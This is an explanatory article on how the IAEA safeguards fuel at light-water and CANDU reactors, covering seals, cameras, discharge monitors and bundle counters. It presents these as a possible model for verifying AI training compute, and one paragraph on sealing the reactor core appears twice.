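# Safeguards for Reactors Refuelled While Running, and What They Imply for Verifying AI Training Compute

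## How the IAEA checks nuclear material, and why timing matters

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. At a power reactor, that material is the fuel. Most power reactors must shut down to change fuel, and IAEA inspectors use the shutdown to check the core. A minority can change fuel while running, which is called online refuelling (or on-load refuelling in IAEA documents). Inspectors can't wait for a refuelling shutdown at these reactors, so they rely on instruments that register each movement of fuel. People who want governments to be able to check how companies train large AI models face a similar difficulty, because the companies do not want to stop training. Some of these people have taken nuclear safeguards as a template.

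### What the IAEA verifies, and under which agreements

Most safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. Each member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and signs an agreement that lets the IAEA check. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some type of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025. The type of agreement determines what inspectors may look at.

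The great majority of these states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including material the state has failed to declare. IAEA (2024) describes the agency as having a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. These agreements cover only the plants, materials or equipment they list. The NPT does not require safeguards in the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each has instead made a voluntary offer, listing civilian facilities from which the IAEA selects some to safeguard. These states may also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024, the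 IAEA therefore concluded that material in the selected facilities had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow.

The current edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists the agency's three aims under a comprehensive agreement: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. The third aim became more important in the 1990s, after undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in some states with comprehensive agreements. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. Instruments at a reactor serve the first two aims.

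Safeguards have limits that outsiders often miss. They do not protect fuel from thieves, which is the state's job. The IAEA publishes guidelines and hopes that reactor designers will follow them, but it cannot order a builder to include a particular feature. It offers "credible assurances" of good behaviour and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

Nuclear material is singled out for safeguards mainly because it can be used to make bombs, but IAEA (1983), in a booklet for general readers, added a practical reason. Explosives, poison gases and bacteria are hard to keep track of, whereas most nuclear materials can be detected by their physical properties and measured accurately. In the early years they were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries.

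### How much material, and how soon

The standard comprehensive agreement defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Nearly every term in the quoted phrase has a technical meaning.

Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or for purposes unknown. Because unknown purposes count, it is enough for inspectors to find that declared material is missing and nobody can show where it went; they do not have to find a weapons programme. The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the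 accounting period.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It includes material that a state would lose in conversion and manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in the device itself. The IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20 per cent. It is 75 kg of uranium-235 for both low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, and natural uranium, about 10 tonnes of which contain that amount.

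The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion. It is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built every necessary plant, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA's *Design Measures to Facilitate Implementation of Safeguards* (1998), a guide for reactor designers, gives figures for the goals and for the number of fuel items that hold a significant quantity. In the table below, light-water reactors are the common type cooled by ordinary water, and heavy-water reactors are the pressure-tube type, such as Canada's CANDU, which can refuel while running. Mixed-oxide fuel is made from plutonium and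 uranium.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (IAEA, 2022) | Timeliness goal (IAEA, 1998) | Fuel items holding that quantity (IAEA, 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | Less than 1 light-water assembly; an estimated 20–35 heavy-water bundles |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months | About 2 light-water assemblies; 100–120 heavy-water bundles |
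| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months | About 5 light-water assemblies; about 550 heavy-water bundles |

The IAEA allows more time to detect the diversion of irradiated fuel than of fresh plutonium fuel, because irradiated fuel is highly radioactive and a state would first have to separate the plutonium chemically. It allows longer still for uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, which a state must enrich further or irradiate in a reactor before it can be used in a weapon.

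Each of the IAEA's timeliness goals is equal to or slightly longer than the longest conversion time in the corresponding range. A state that needed only one month to process irradiated fuel could therefore have its metal components ready two months before the IAEA's three-month goal expired. However, conversion times assume that every plant has been built and tested in advance. Few states have done this, so a state would typically need longer.

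The 2022 glossary keeps the 1998 significant quantities but defines the timeliness part of the inspection goal without specifying a number of months. The agency's use of timing has also loosened. Under an earlier edition, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, but longer times were acceptable in a state where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Today the IAEA writes separate approaches for many states, each with its own targets for how probable detection should be and how soon it should happen. The periods of one, three and twelve months are best read as a general yardstick that the agency may adjust for a particular country.

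### Counting fuel that comes in pieces

Material accountancy means keeping and checking records of how much nuclear material is present and how it moves. This is relatively simple at most reactors, where the fuel arrives as sealed metal rods fixed together in assemblies (the short ones in heavy-water reactors are called bundles). Most assemblies have a serial number, and they normally stay intact while on site. The IAEA calls such a plant an item facility, where inspectors count and identify objects without having to weigh powders or sample liquids.

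The basic unit of nuclear material accounting is the material balance area, a zone for which the operator can determine all the material that enters, leaves and is inside. A whole power station usually forms one such area, so the official inventory does not change when the operator moves an assembly from the fresh-fuel store into the core, or from the core into the storage pool. The operator must still log these moves, because an inspector worried about diversion wants to know about them.

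The operator keeps two sets of records. Accounting records show how much of each material is present, where it is, and every change. Operating records show how the plant ran, including the heat the reactor produced over a given period and the location of each fuel element at any time. The state sends the IAEA reports based on these records, and must report changes in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.

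About once a year the operator takes stock of all nuclear material on site, and the IAEA checks the result in a physical inventory verification. Inspectors compare the operator's itemised list with the records, count the items, read serial numbers and measure the radiation from some of the fuel to confirm that it matches the list. At an item facility the count should match the records exactly, and any discrepancy calls for an investigation.

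Inspectors measure only a sample of items. For fresh low-enriched fuel, the IAEA aims for a 50 per cent chance of detecting that all the nuclear material is missing from one assembly, but a state would need about five light-water assemblies to obtain a significant quantity. If it replaced five with substitutes, and inspectors checked a random half of all the assemblies with instruments that made no mistakes, they would miss all five substitutes only about one time in 32.

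The number of fuel assemblies is known more reliably than the amount of nuclear material in them. The uranium in a fresh assembly is measured at the factory, and the IAEA verifies the figure there or at the reactor. The operator calculates the plutonium that builds up during irradiation from each assembly's history in the core, and nobody routinely weighs it. The plutonium figure for a spent assembly can therefore be no more accurate than the operating records.

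### Keeping what an inspection established

An inventory verification confirms what nuclear material is present only on the day it happens. A comprehensive safeguards agreement limits routine inspection at a reactor to 50 person-days a year, where a person-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours, so no inspector is there for most of the year. Between inspections, the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance.

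Containment here means the physical features that stop anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected, such as the walls of a store, the lid of a vessel or the body of a transport flask. (Reactor engineers use the same word for the building that holds in radioactivity after an accident.) Seals close the openings. They are meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it, and a determined person can cut one in seconds. Inspectors must examine the enclosure and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because someone could get in another way and leave the seal intact.

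Surveillance is the collection of information by inspectors or by recording devices, mainly cameras and radiation detectors. Two types of detector are made specifically for reactors that refuel while running. A core discharge monitor sits close to the reactor and registers irradiated fuel bundles as they leave the core. A bundle counter, further along, counts them on their way to the storage pool. Both work unattended, so the IAEA has to protect them against the plant's own staff. It builds the equipment to show signs of tampering, authenticates the data so that nobody can substitute a false recording, and collects reports on whether each device is working.

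The IAEA uses cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what inspectors once verified has not changed since, so they do not have to measure everything again at the next visit. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the IAEA can no longer rely on its earlier verification of whatever the device was covering. It does not conclude that someone has stolen fuel, but it treats even an accidental loss of surveillance as a potential safeguards concern. It may have to verify the fuel again, which is expensive and disrupts the plant. Where fuel is difficult to re-verify, the agency normally covers it with two independent devices, so that one failure does not break the record.

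### Two threats at a reactor

One way for a state to get plutonium from a safeguarded reactor is to remove declared fuel, most usefully spent fuel, which already contains plutonium. To hide the loss, it could replace the missing fuel with dummy assemblies, falsify the records, or borrow fuel from another plant during the inspection. The IAEA can counter borrowing by inspecting several plants at once.

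An operator could instead leave the declared fuel alone, irradiate undeclared uranium in or near the core for a while, and then remove it. The IAEA gives this as its example of misuse of a facility. When uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. In its 1998 guide, the agency aimed to detect unrecorded production of 8 kg or more of plutonium in a year.

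Accountancy is good at detecting the removal of declared fuel. If an assembly is missing, the count is short, and if a dummy has taken its place, a radiation measurement should expose it. Counting is nearly useless against undeclared irradiation, because the extra uranium was never in the records and every declared assembly is still where it should be. The evidence is instead in undeclared movements of material into the reactor and radioactive material out of it. To catch them, the IAEA has to know about every occasion on which material could have passed in or out of the core, so it wants seals, cameras and discharge monitors even at a plant whose accounts always balance.

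### How often the instruments must look

The IAEA bases the frequency of surveillance images on "the estimated operating time required to accomplish a diversion". If a diversion would take ten minutes, a camera that captures one frame a minute, or even somewhat fewer, is enough. If the camera captured one frame every half hour, the whole diversion could happen between two pictures.

When the rule is applied to a whole plant, the monitoring required depends heavily on how often the reactor is refuelled. The IAEA can seal an area or watch it intermittently for long periods if refuelling happens only at long intervals, but it needs to monitor some of the possible fuel routes continuously if the operator may move fuel every day.

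The surveillance rule sets how often instruments must record, based on how long a theft takes. It is separate from the timeliness goal, which sets how soon the IAEA must examine the evidence, based on how long a state needs to make weapon components after the theft. For spent fuel, the goal is three months, while a theft may take minutes. A camera recording one frame a minute takes about 130,000 pictures in three months. Inspectors can review them weeks after a theft and still meet the goal, provided that the camera was working during the theft.

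### Training compute

A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that computation. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) During a run, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the rest of the training state, from which they can resume. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Proposals to verify training compute start from the observation that models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and that the largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks, in buildings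 that draw as much electricity as a town. An inspector could in principle count the chips and meter the power, whereas a dataset or algorithm can be copied without anything going missing. These reasons resemble the ones the IAEA gave in 1983 for singling out nuclear material, but the resemblance is closer for chips than for compute, because arithmetic leaves behind no stock that an inspector could find later, as plutonium does in a spent-fuel pool. Anyone who wants to know how much computation took place therefore needs a record made at the time, or has to work it out from what the run consumed and produced.

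## Light-water reactors: a core sealed between refuelling shutdowns

At most power reactors, inspectors can look at the fuel every year or two, so they don't have to rely on records alone to work out what happened to it. A light-water reactor keeps its fuel in a thick steel vessel, under water at high pressure. Nobody can take an assembly out until the operator has shut the reactor down and removed the lid. The operator then replaces between a fifth and a half of the fuel. According to the IAEA's 1998 guide for reactor designers, these refuellings are normally the only times inspectors have access to the core. After each one, the IAEA seals the core until the next.

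The seal matters because a state would need to remove only about one assembly in a hundred to obtain a significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kg. About two irradiated assemblies contain that much, and a large pressurised-water reactor (the most common light-water design) holds around 200. If the operator replaces a third of the core during a shutdown, more than 30 significant quantities move from the vessel to the storage pool.

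### One refuelling, step by step

Inspectors check the fresh fuel first. To save money, operators often take delivery shortly before the shutdown, then move the fuel under water, where it is harder to check. The IAEA therefore has only a short time to inspect it, after the last assembly arrives and before the first goes into the water. The fuel usually comes in containers that already carry IAEA seals, according to the agency's 2014 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*. An inspector cuts the seals, counts the assemblies and reads their serial numbers. Inspectors may also measure the enrichment of some assemblies with a gamma-ray detector.

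Fresh mixed-oxide fuel gets much closer attention, because one assembly contains up to about 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. Inspectors check it every month while it is in storage, and they watch the operator load it, either in person or with an underwater camera.

Before the operator opens the vessel, an inspector removes the old seal, and from then on the IAEA watches the reactor area by camera. The inspector may add a temporary camera in case the main one fails. The operator lifts off the lid, floods the space above the core with clear water and connects that space to the storage pool. The operator can then move assemblies between core and pool without lifting them out of the water, which cools the fuel and shields the staff from its radiation.

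The cameras are mainly there to detect transport flasks, the heavy shielded containers an operator would need to remove irradiated fuel from the building. The IAEA arranges with the operator that no spent fuel leaves during refuelling, so the operator would have to explain any flask in the pictures. At most boiling-water reactors, and at pressurised-water reactors of Russian or Siemens design, the spent-fuel pool is in the same building as the reactor. One surveillance system can cover both, but a single failure can then leave both unwatched. At most other pressurised-water reactors, the pool is in a separate building, so the IAEA can watch the pool and separately seal or watch the reactor building's hatch.

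Inspectors check the core after the operator finishes loading it and before the lid goes back on. The operator has to confirm then that the loading went as planned, so the IAEA does its own check at the same time. Inspectors count the assemblies and use the operator's underwater television system to read the serial numbers. They can usually tell new assemblies from those that have already been through a cycle. If the operator has emptied the whole core into the pool, inspectors can check the fuel there instead.

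A forger could copy a serial number onto a dummy, so inspectors also look for Cerenkov light, the faint blue and ultraviolet glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. Seen from directly above, the glow is brightest right beside the fuel rods. Inspectors use this pattern to tell an irradiated assembly from an object that is not fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

After the operator closes the vessel, the inspectors seal the core. They usually attach the seal to the missile shield, a heavy barrier over the vessel, or to another component that anyone would have to move to reach the lid. They thread a wire through several points so that nobody can move the barrier without breaking the wire. One arrangement combines a metal cap seal, which encloses the ends of the wire and has a unique marking on the inside, with an electronic seal, which stores when it was applied and its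 current status. The IAEA can also keep a camera trained on the closed vessel as an independent check.

Finally, the inspectors seal the core. They usually attach the seal to the missile shield, a heavy barrier over the vessel, or to another component that must be moved to reach the lid. They thread a wire through several points so that nobody can move the barrier without breaking the wire. One arrangement combines a metal cap seal, which encloses the ends of the wire and has a unique marking on the inside, with an electronic seal, which records when it was applied and its current status. The IAEA can also keep a camera pointed at the closed vessel as an independent check.

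The core usually stays under seal for the whole operating period, typically 12 to 18 months. In the standard scheme, inspectors return every three months to check the seal and the camera records, in line with the timeliness goal for irradiated fuel. At some plants, radiation or contamination prevents inspectors from reaching the seal while the reactor runs, so they have to rely on a camera aimed at the vessel closure, with its recorder outside the dangerous area.

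This routine also guards against undeclared irradiation. Nobody can add extra uranium to a core without breaking the seal. While the vessel is open, the IAEA has to establish that material moves only between the core and the pool. Inspectors then search the pool for anything that should not be there.

### The gap between the core check and the seal

In its 1998 guide, the IAEA admitted one "obvious weakness" in this approach. After inspectors check the core, the IAEA relies only on cameras to show that nobody alters it before it is sealed, and the cameras may miss assemblies moving between the core and the pool.

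A state could exploit this gap by having the operator move two irradiated assemblies into the pool after the core check and put fresh fuel or dummies in their place. The operator then closes the vessel, and the inspectors unknowingly seal a core that is missing 8 kg of plutonium. Later the operator causes a camera failure at the pool and takes the two assemblies away. If the IAEA responds by rechecking the whole pool, the number of assemblies will match the records. The substitutes are in the core under an intact seal, where nobody will look until the next refuelling. That may be a year or more after the diversion, while the goal is to detect it within three months.

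The IAEA's remedy is to check the pool during the same visit that inspectors attach the seal. The two assemblies are still in the pool then, so the count is two too high. To avoid this, the operator would have to remove them from the building before the sealing, which means bringing a flask past the cameras when no flask should be there. The remedy still depends on cameras, but only to detect a large container, which is much easier than following single assemblies.

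The IAEA also suggested a surveillance system that would register items going into and out of the core itself. Sixteen years later, the IAEA's 2014 guide still had equipment between the core and the pool on its list of features for designers to consider, which suggests that it had not become standard. (At CANDU reactors, the IAEA counts discharged fuel continuously.)

Camera surveillance is sometimes inconclusive, and Harms and Rodriguez list this first among the problems the IAEA had met. Many of the causes are mundane. An operator may want to turn off every light in the reactor building during a leak test, a spotlight can dazzle a lens, and a crane can block the view. An operator who wanted a gap in the record could therefore give plenty of innocent explanations for it.

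Fuel design has also made the pictures harder to interpret. Staff can take many modern assemblies apart to replace a faulty rod, and loose rods pack more tightly than whole assemblies, so a flask may hold more fuel than its declared capacity. Inspectors used to assume that a flask they recognised held no more than that capacity, but by 1998 the IAEA no longer accepted this. If a flask appeared in the surveillance record, the agency concluded that it had lost its knowledge of the spent fuel and needed to verify the pool again, normally at the next annual inventory.

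At light-water reactors, the IAEA depends on seals and cameras between inspections, because a count every 12 to 18 months could not meet a three-month goal by itself.

### What a shutdown gives inspectors

During a refuelling shutdown, inspectors can see the core and count all the fuel, and outsiders can notice that the reactor has stopped. Inspectors have none of these advantages at a reactor that refuels while running.

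Inspectors can see the core of a light-water reactor during a shutdown because water is transparent. Some newer designs use liquid sodium or a lead-bismuth mixture as coolant, and both are opaque, so inspectors could not see the fuel even with the reactor stopped and open. The IAEA suggested in 2014 that it might use the operator's own viewing systems at such plants, but it would first need a way to verify that the images were genuine, which could be technically difficult.

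Counting all the fuel at one time prevents an operator from showing inspectors the same assemblies twice. The plant's fuel is in the fresh-fuel store, the core and the pool. If inspectors counted the pool in March and the core in June, with no seal or camera in between, the operator could move two assemblies from the pool to the core and have them counted in both. During a shutdown, inspectors can check all three places in a short period, and they can close off the core before they count the pool.

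A large power station cannot easily hide a shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International's *Power production resumes at OL3* describes an outage at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland that involved about 2,000 work activities and about 1,000 subcontractors' employees, around half of them from abroad. The operator, TVO, also reports its outages publicly, as in *Annual outages completed in Olkiluoto for the year 2025* (2025). A state that opened such a reactor in mid-cycle would have to explain a loss of electricity as well as a broken seal.

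Instruments outside the reactor building can also detect a shutdown. In *Stand-off nuclear reactor monitoring with neutron detectors for safeguards and non-proliferation applications*, van der Ende, Li and colleagues (2019) put a neutron detector in a trailer 69 metres from the core of a Canadian research reactor. The count rate rose and fell with the reactor's power through shutdowns and start-ups, and the signal was typically more than ten times the background. This reactor refuelled while running, so a steady power reading would not have shown whether anyone was changing the fuel. The researchers found that the number of neutrons per unit of power shifted with the mix of fissile isotopes in the core, but they tracked this over weeks and months, far too slowly to catch a single fuel movement.

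A visible shutdown is weaker evidence than a seal, because reactors also shut down for repairs and faults without anyone opening the vessel. Shutdowns of small reactors may also be hard to detect. The IAEA expects some small modular reactors to give off so little heat that it will be hard to tell from satellites and other remote sensors whether they are running.

### Practice since 1998

The steps at the reactor have hardly changed. The 2014 guide has the same sequence of opening, checking and sealing. In 2019, van der Ende and colleagues still listed seals on the reactor head, equipment hatches and transfer canals as typical measures, and described the IAEA as "relatively satisfied" with its approach at most power reactors.

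The frequency of inspections and the warning inspectors give have changed more. In 1996, Harms and Rodriguez reported three to four quarterly inspections a year at a light-water reactor. The IAEA was then testing a system in Switzerland that sent images and seal data from a storage facility electronically. Harms and Rodriguez expected that with such equipment, one unannounced inspection, in addition to the annual inventory, might replace the quarterly ones. By 2014, the IAEA was using unannounced and short-notice inspections and remote data transmission. The agency now tailors its approach to each state, so inspectors may no longer check seals every three months in every country.

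Surprise is of limited use for refuelling inspections, which have to follow the operator's calendar. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections, although it also allows some unannounced ones. In *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities*, Curtis, Gitau and colleagues (2013) were concerned that any warning gives an operator time to hide undeclared activities. They noted that at light-water reactors the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to cover the time between the warning and the inspection. Fuel moves rarely and on a schedule, so an inspector is typically present when it does, or the IAEA may install extra equipment.

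Some operators are also leaving more time between shutdowns. Olkiluoto 3 has moved to an 18-month cycle, and its design allows up to 24 months. An annual inventory can then fall mid-cycle, when inspectors cannot see the core and have to rely on the seal.

Some proposed small reactors would run for ten years or more on one load of fuel. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a research project description from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, questions whether methods developed for refuelling every year or two would be adequate for them. The IAEA acknowledged in 2014 that a core nobody opens is harder to steal from. However, a reactor built to go that long without refuelling would probably start with far more fuel than it needs to keep the chain reaction going, and designers offset the excess with neutron absorbers that burn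 away gradually. Uranium inserted to make plutonium would also absorb neutrons, so an outside observer could confuse the two. The IAEA suggests confirming before start-up that nobody could insert or remove anything, and then relying on seals and surveillance.

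## CANDU reactors: counting fuel that moves every day

The operator of a CANDU reactor changes a little of the fuel almost every day while the reactor runs at full power, so the core is never open and the fuel on site is never all standing still. The reactor also has no lid that the IAEA could seal until the next shutdown. The IAEA instead counts spent bundles as they leave the core and again as they enter the storage pool. The two counts should match each other and the operator's log.

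Canada built its 19 CANDUs over about two decades. Others run in Argentina, China, India, Pakistan, Romania and South Korea, according to Kanasewich's overview in *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*. Engineers had to add the counting instruments to some of these reactors after the design was finished, and some plants ran for years without them.

### Changing fuel at full power

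A CANDU core has several hundred horizontal tubes. Pressurised heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, flows through them to carry away the heat. At Pickering, a large station in Ontario, each reactor has 380 or 390 tubes, and each tube holds 12 fuel bundles end to end, so a core holds about 4,600 bundles (Vizmuller, 2016, *Fuel Defect Detection and Location Methods at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station*). Each bundle is roughly half a metre long.

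To refuel a tube, operators in the control room send a fuelling machine to each end. The machines clamp on, raise their internal pressure to match the coolant's, and remove the plugs that close the tube. One machine pushes fresh bundles in while the other receives the same number of spent bundles at the far end. Both machines then replace the plugs, lower their pressure and detach. The one holding the spent fuel carries it to a port that leads to the pool.

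A refuelling visit typically replaces four, six or eight bundles. At Pickering, the operator puts four fresh bundles into each tube near the centre of the core about every four months. The bundles already in the tube move along by four places, so each bundle is pushed out three visits, or about a year, after it went in. Tubes near the edge get eight fresh bundles per visit.

The operator has to refuel this often because natural uranium gives the core very little reserve to keep the chain reaction going. *CANDU Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Whitlock, 2007) argues that the small reserve and frequent refuelling make the reactor harder to misuse. Extra uranium in the core would absorb neutrons that the reactor cannot spare, and the fuelling machines already work close to their maximum rate, so an operator has little room for undeclared irradiation. Whitlock managed safeguards work at Atomic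 Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the company that designed the CANDU.

Those constraints limit how much a state could do in secret, but they don't stop it from misusing ordinary fuel. Whitlock put plutonium-239 at 66 per cent of the plutonium from normal CANDU fuel, close to the 63 per cent for a pressurised-water reactor. A bundle that leaves the core early contains less plutonium, but a larger share of it is plutonium-239, which weapon designers prefer. Taking fuel out early requires an extra shutdown at a light-water reactor, but only an extra visit by the fuelling machines at a CANDU.

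Nobody can watch the fuel during refuelling. The bundles travel from one closed metal container to another, in a shielded vault where Whitlock put the radiation at about 1,000 rem an hour, enough to deliver a fatal dose within the hour. The IAEA's 1998 guide calls transparent shielding, such as the clear water over an open light-water core, impractical for a reactor that refuels while running, and treats the bundles in a CANDU core as inaccessible. Whitlock put a question mark after the reactor core in a list of the places where the IAEA takes inventory at a CANDU.

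The IAEA therefore has to work out what is in the core from what has gone in and come out. If an operator could discharge bundles unseen, it could claim they were still in the core, and no inspector could check.

### From the core to a sealed stack

A spent bundle leaves the reactor through the end fitting, the section of tube that the fuelling machine clamps on to. The end fittings have no shielding, so the bundle's radiation escapes into the vault, where a core discharge monitor facing the ends of the tubes records a sharp pulse.

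The pulse contains gamma rays, which come straight from fission products in the fuel, and neutrons, most of which come from the heavy water around it. A gamma ray with an energy above 2.2 million electronvolts (MeV) can knock the neutron out of a deuterium nucleus in the water. Gamma rays that energetic come mostly from fission products that decay very quickly, so a strong neutron pulse means the fuel was in a working reactor shortly before. Once a reactor has shut down, the neutron signal soon becomes very weak. According to the IAEA's guide, the gamma signal remains distinctive for about a year, so the monitor can keep working through a long outage.

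The IAEA can read the number of bundles and the direction of refuelling from the pulses. Even when no fuel is moving, the monitor records a background signal that follows the reactor's power, because coolant becomes slightly radioactive as it passes through the core and leaves through unshielded pipes near the monitor. If the background disappeared while the plant was generating electricity, the IAEA would know that the detector had failed or that someone had interfered with it.

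The 1998 guide also describes an alternative without discharge monitors, which the IAEA used at some single-unit CANDU-6 plants. Four video cameras watch the two faces of the reactor and the routes of the fuelling machines. Simple radiation detectors sit at the ports for fresh fuel and maintenance, in case an operator tries to remove spent fuel through one of them. The cameras can show that a machine visited a tube or went somewhere unusual but, unlike a discharge monitor, they cannot show how many bundles it was carrying.

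After the machine delivers its load, the bundles pass a bundle counter in the passage to the pool. The counter has gamma detectors at several closely spaced points, and the order in which they respond shows the direction of travel. Direction matters because operators sometimes bring bundles back from the pool to the reactor, as the IAEA reported in *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer*. A counter that could not detect direction would count a bundle that entered the pool, left and re-entered as three bundles.

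Cameras cover the entire water surface of the pool. An operator can move bundles underwater without causing concern, but removing one requires lifting it through the surface, probably in a transport flask. The IAEA treats the walls and the water surface as the boundary of the storage area.

Cameras alone would be a fragile safeguard for years of accumulated fuel, so the IAEA also seals the bundles in batches. Staff lay the bundles on trays and stack the trays. Before the oldest bundles in a stack have been there three months, the operator covers the stack and an inspector supervises the sealing. Each seal has a distinctive ultrasonic signature, which inspectors record at the start and can read again under water.

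From then on, both a seal and a camera protect the stack. If the cameras fail, inspectors can check the seals instead of measuring each fuel bundle. Only the bundles not yet in a sealed stack may need individual checks.

The pool holds at least ten years of discharged fuel, after which the operator has to move older bundles into dry storage containers, usually on the same site. Each transfer takes fuel across the boundary that the cameras monitor, so the IAEA has to verify it separately.

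### When the counts disagree

Suppose the operator's log shows eight bundles leaving one tube. The discharge monitor and the bundle counter should each record eight. The table gives some combinations of counts and what might explain them.

| Discharge monitor | Bundle counter | Operator's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The bundles took the normal route |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | Two bundles are still in the fuelling machine, two left by another route, or the counter missed two |
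| 6 | 8 | 8 | The monitor missed two bundles, or two entered the passage from somewhere else |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | The operator made a mistake in the log, or discharged two bundles without declaring them |

The IAEA states in its guide that a mismatch between the monitor and the counter would indicate fuel leaving its normal path. Inspectors would know where to look, since the missing bundles must have left that path somewhere between the two instruments. They can check the camera recordings for the period of the mismatch, look at the other ports and ask the operator where the fuelling machine went.

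A bundle may sit in the fuelling machine for hours before it reaches the pool. An analyst who compared the total leaving the core with the total arriving at the pool at midnight could therefore find a shortage that disappears by morning. It is more useful to match each load of fuel leaving the core with the same load arriving at the pool.

The two instruments can agree even when the operator is cheating. If an operator irradiated undeclared uranium and sent it to the pool by the usual route, both instruments would count it. Their counts would then differ from the log, which is why the IAEA compares all three. If the operator logged the extra material as ordinary fuel, all three would match, but the material would be in the official inventory, and the operator would still have to remove it from a pool monitored by cameras.

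### A significant quantity every two weeks

It takes 100–120 irradiated CANDU bundles to make up a significant quantity of plutonium, so each holds about 70 or 80 grams, whereas a single light-water assembly holds about 4 kg. An inspector can therefore tolerate losing track of one bundle for a while, but the number of bundles that pass through the plant makes accounting difficult.

Vizmuller gives about 17,000 bundles a year for Pickering as of August 2016. Only six of the station's eight reactors were running, so the average per reactor is a sixth of that. Vizmuller counts 772,800 fuel rods in the working cores. With 28 rods in a bundle and 12 bundles in a tube, that makes 2,300 tubes, which exactly matches four reactors with 380 tubes each and two with 390. The other two reactors are Units 2 and 3. The *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024* (2025),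 published by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the country's regulator, lists both as being in safe storage.

For six reactors, the calculation is:

- 17,000 bundles ÷ 6 reactors ≈ 2,830 bundles per reactor per year, or about 7.8 a day
- 100 bundles ÷ 7.8 a day ≈ 13 days
- 120 bundles ÷ 7.8 a day ≈ 15 days

Each reactor therefore discharged one significant quantity of plutonium about every two weeks. (Dividing by eight would give 17 to 21 days.) The whole station discharged one every two to three days. Pickering's total has since fallen because Units 1 and 4 shut permanently in late 2024, but this does not change the rate for a single working reactor.

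Vizmuller's figure of about 365 days for the average time a bundle spends in the core also does not fit. At 17,000 bundles a year, the six cores would take about 19 months to turn over. If the average stay were a year, each reactor would discharge a significant quantity every eight to ten days. Data from Bruce, another Ontario station, support the slower rate. A 1990 paper on discharge monitors there puts the output of a CANDU at 55–65 bundles a week, or one significant quantity every 11 to 15 days.

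The IAEA's timeliness goal for irradiated fuel is three months. In that time, a Pickering reactor discharges about 710 bundles, which contain six or seven significant quantities. It discharges 24 to 28 significant quantities between annual inventories, so an annual count alone would be far too slow.

A state could take one bundle in 25 for a year, and would be unlikely to take every bundle for two weeks instead. The slower diversion would still yield about 113 bundles, enough for a significant quantity, but only about 28 would be missing from the count after three months. Small counting errors would also add up. If the bundle counters missed one bundle in a hundred at random, they would miss 170 a year across the station, or about one and a half significant quantities. An operator could blame errors of that size for a real loss, so the IAEA needs counters that are almost always right and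 a second count to catch their errors.

### Building and testing the instruments

AECL engineers were working on bundle counters by the late 1970s. In *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program*, Stirling, Allen and Shorey traced the work to the need for instruments that could run unattended at reactors refuelled while running. They also found that the design of the fuel-handling equipment strongly influenced the cost and effectiveness of safeguards.

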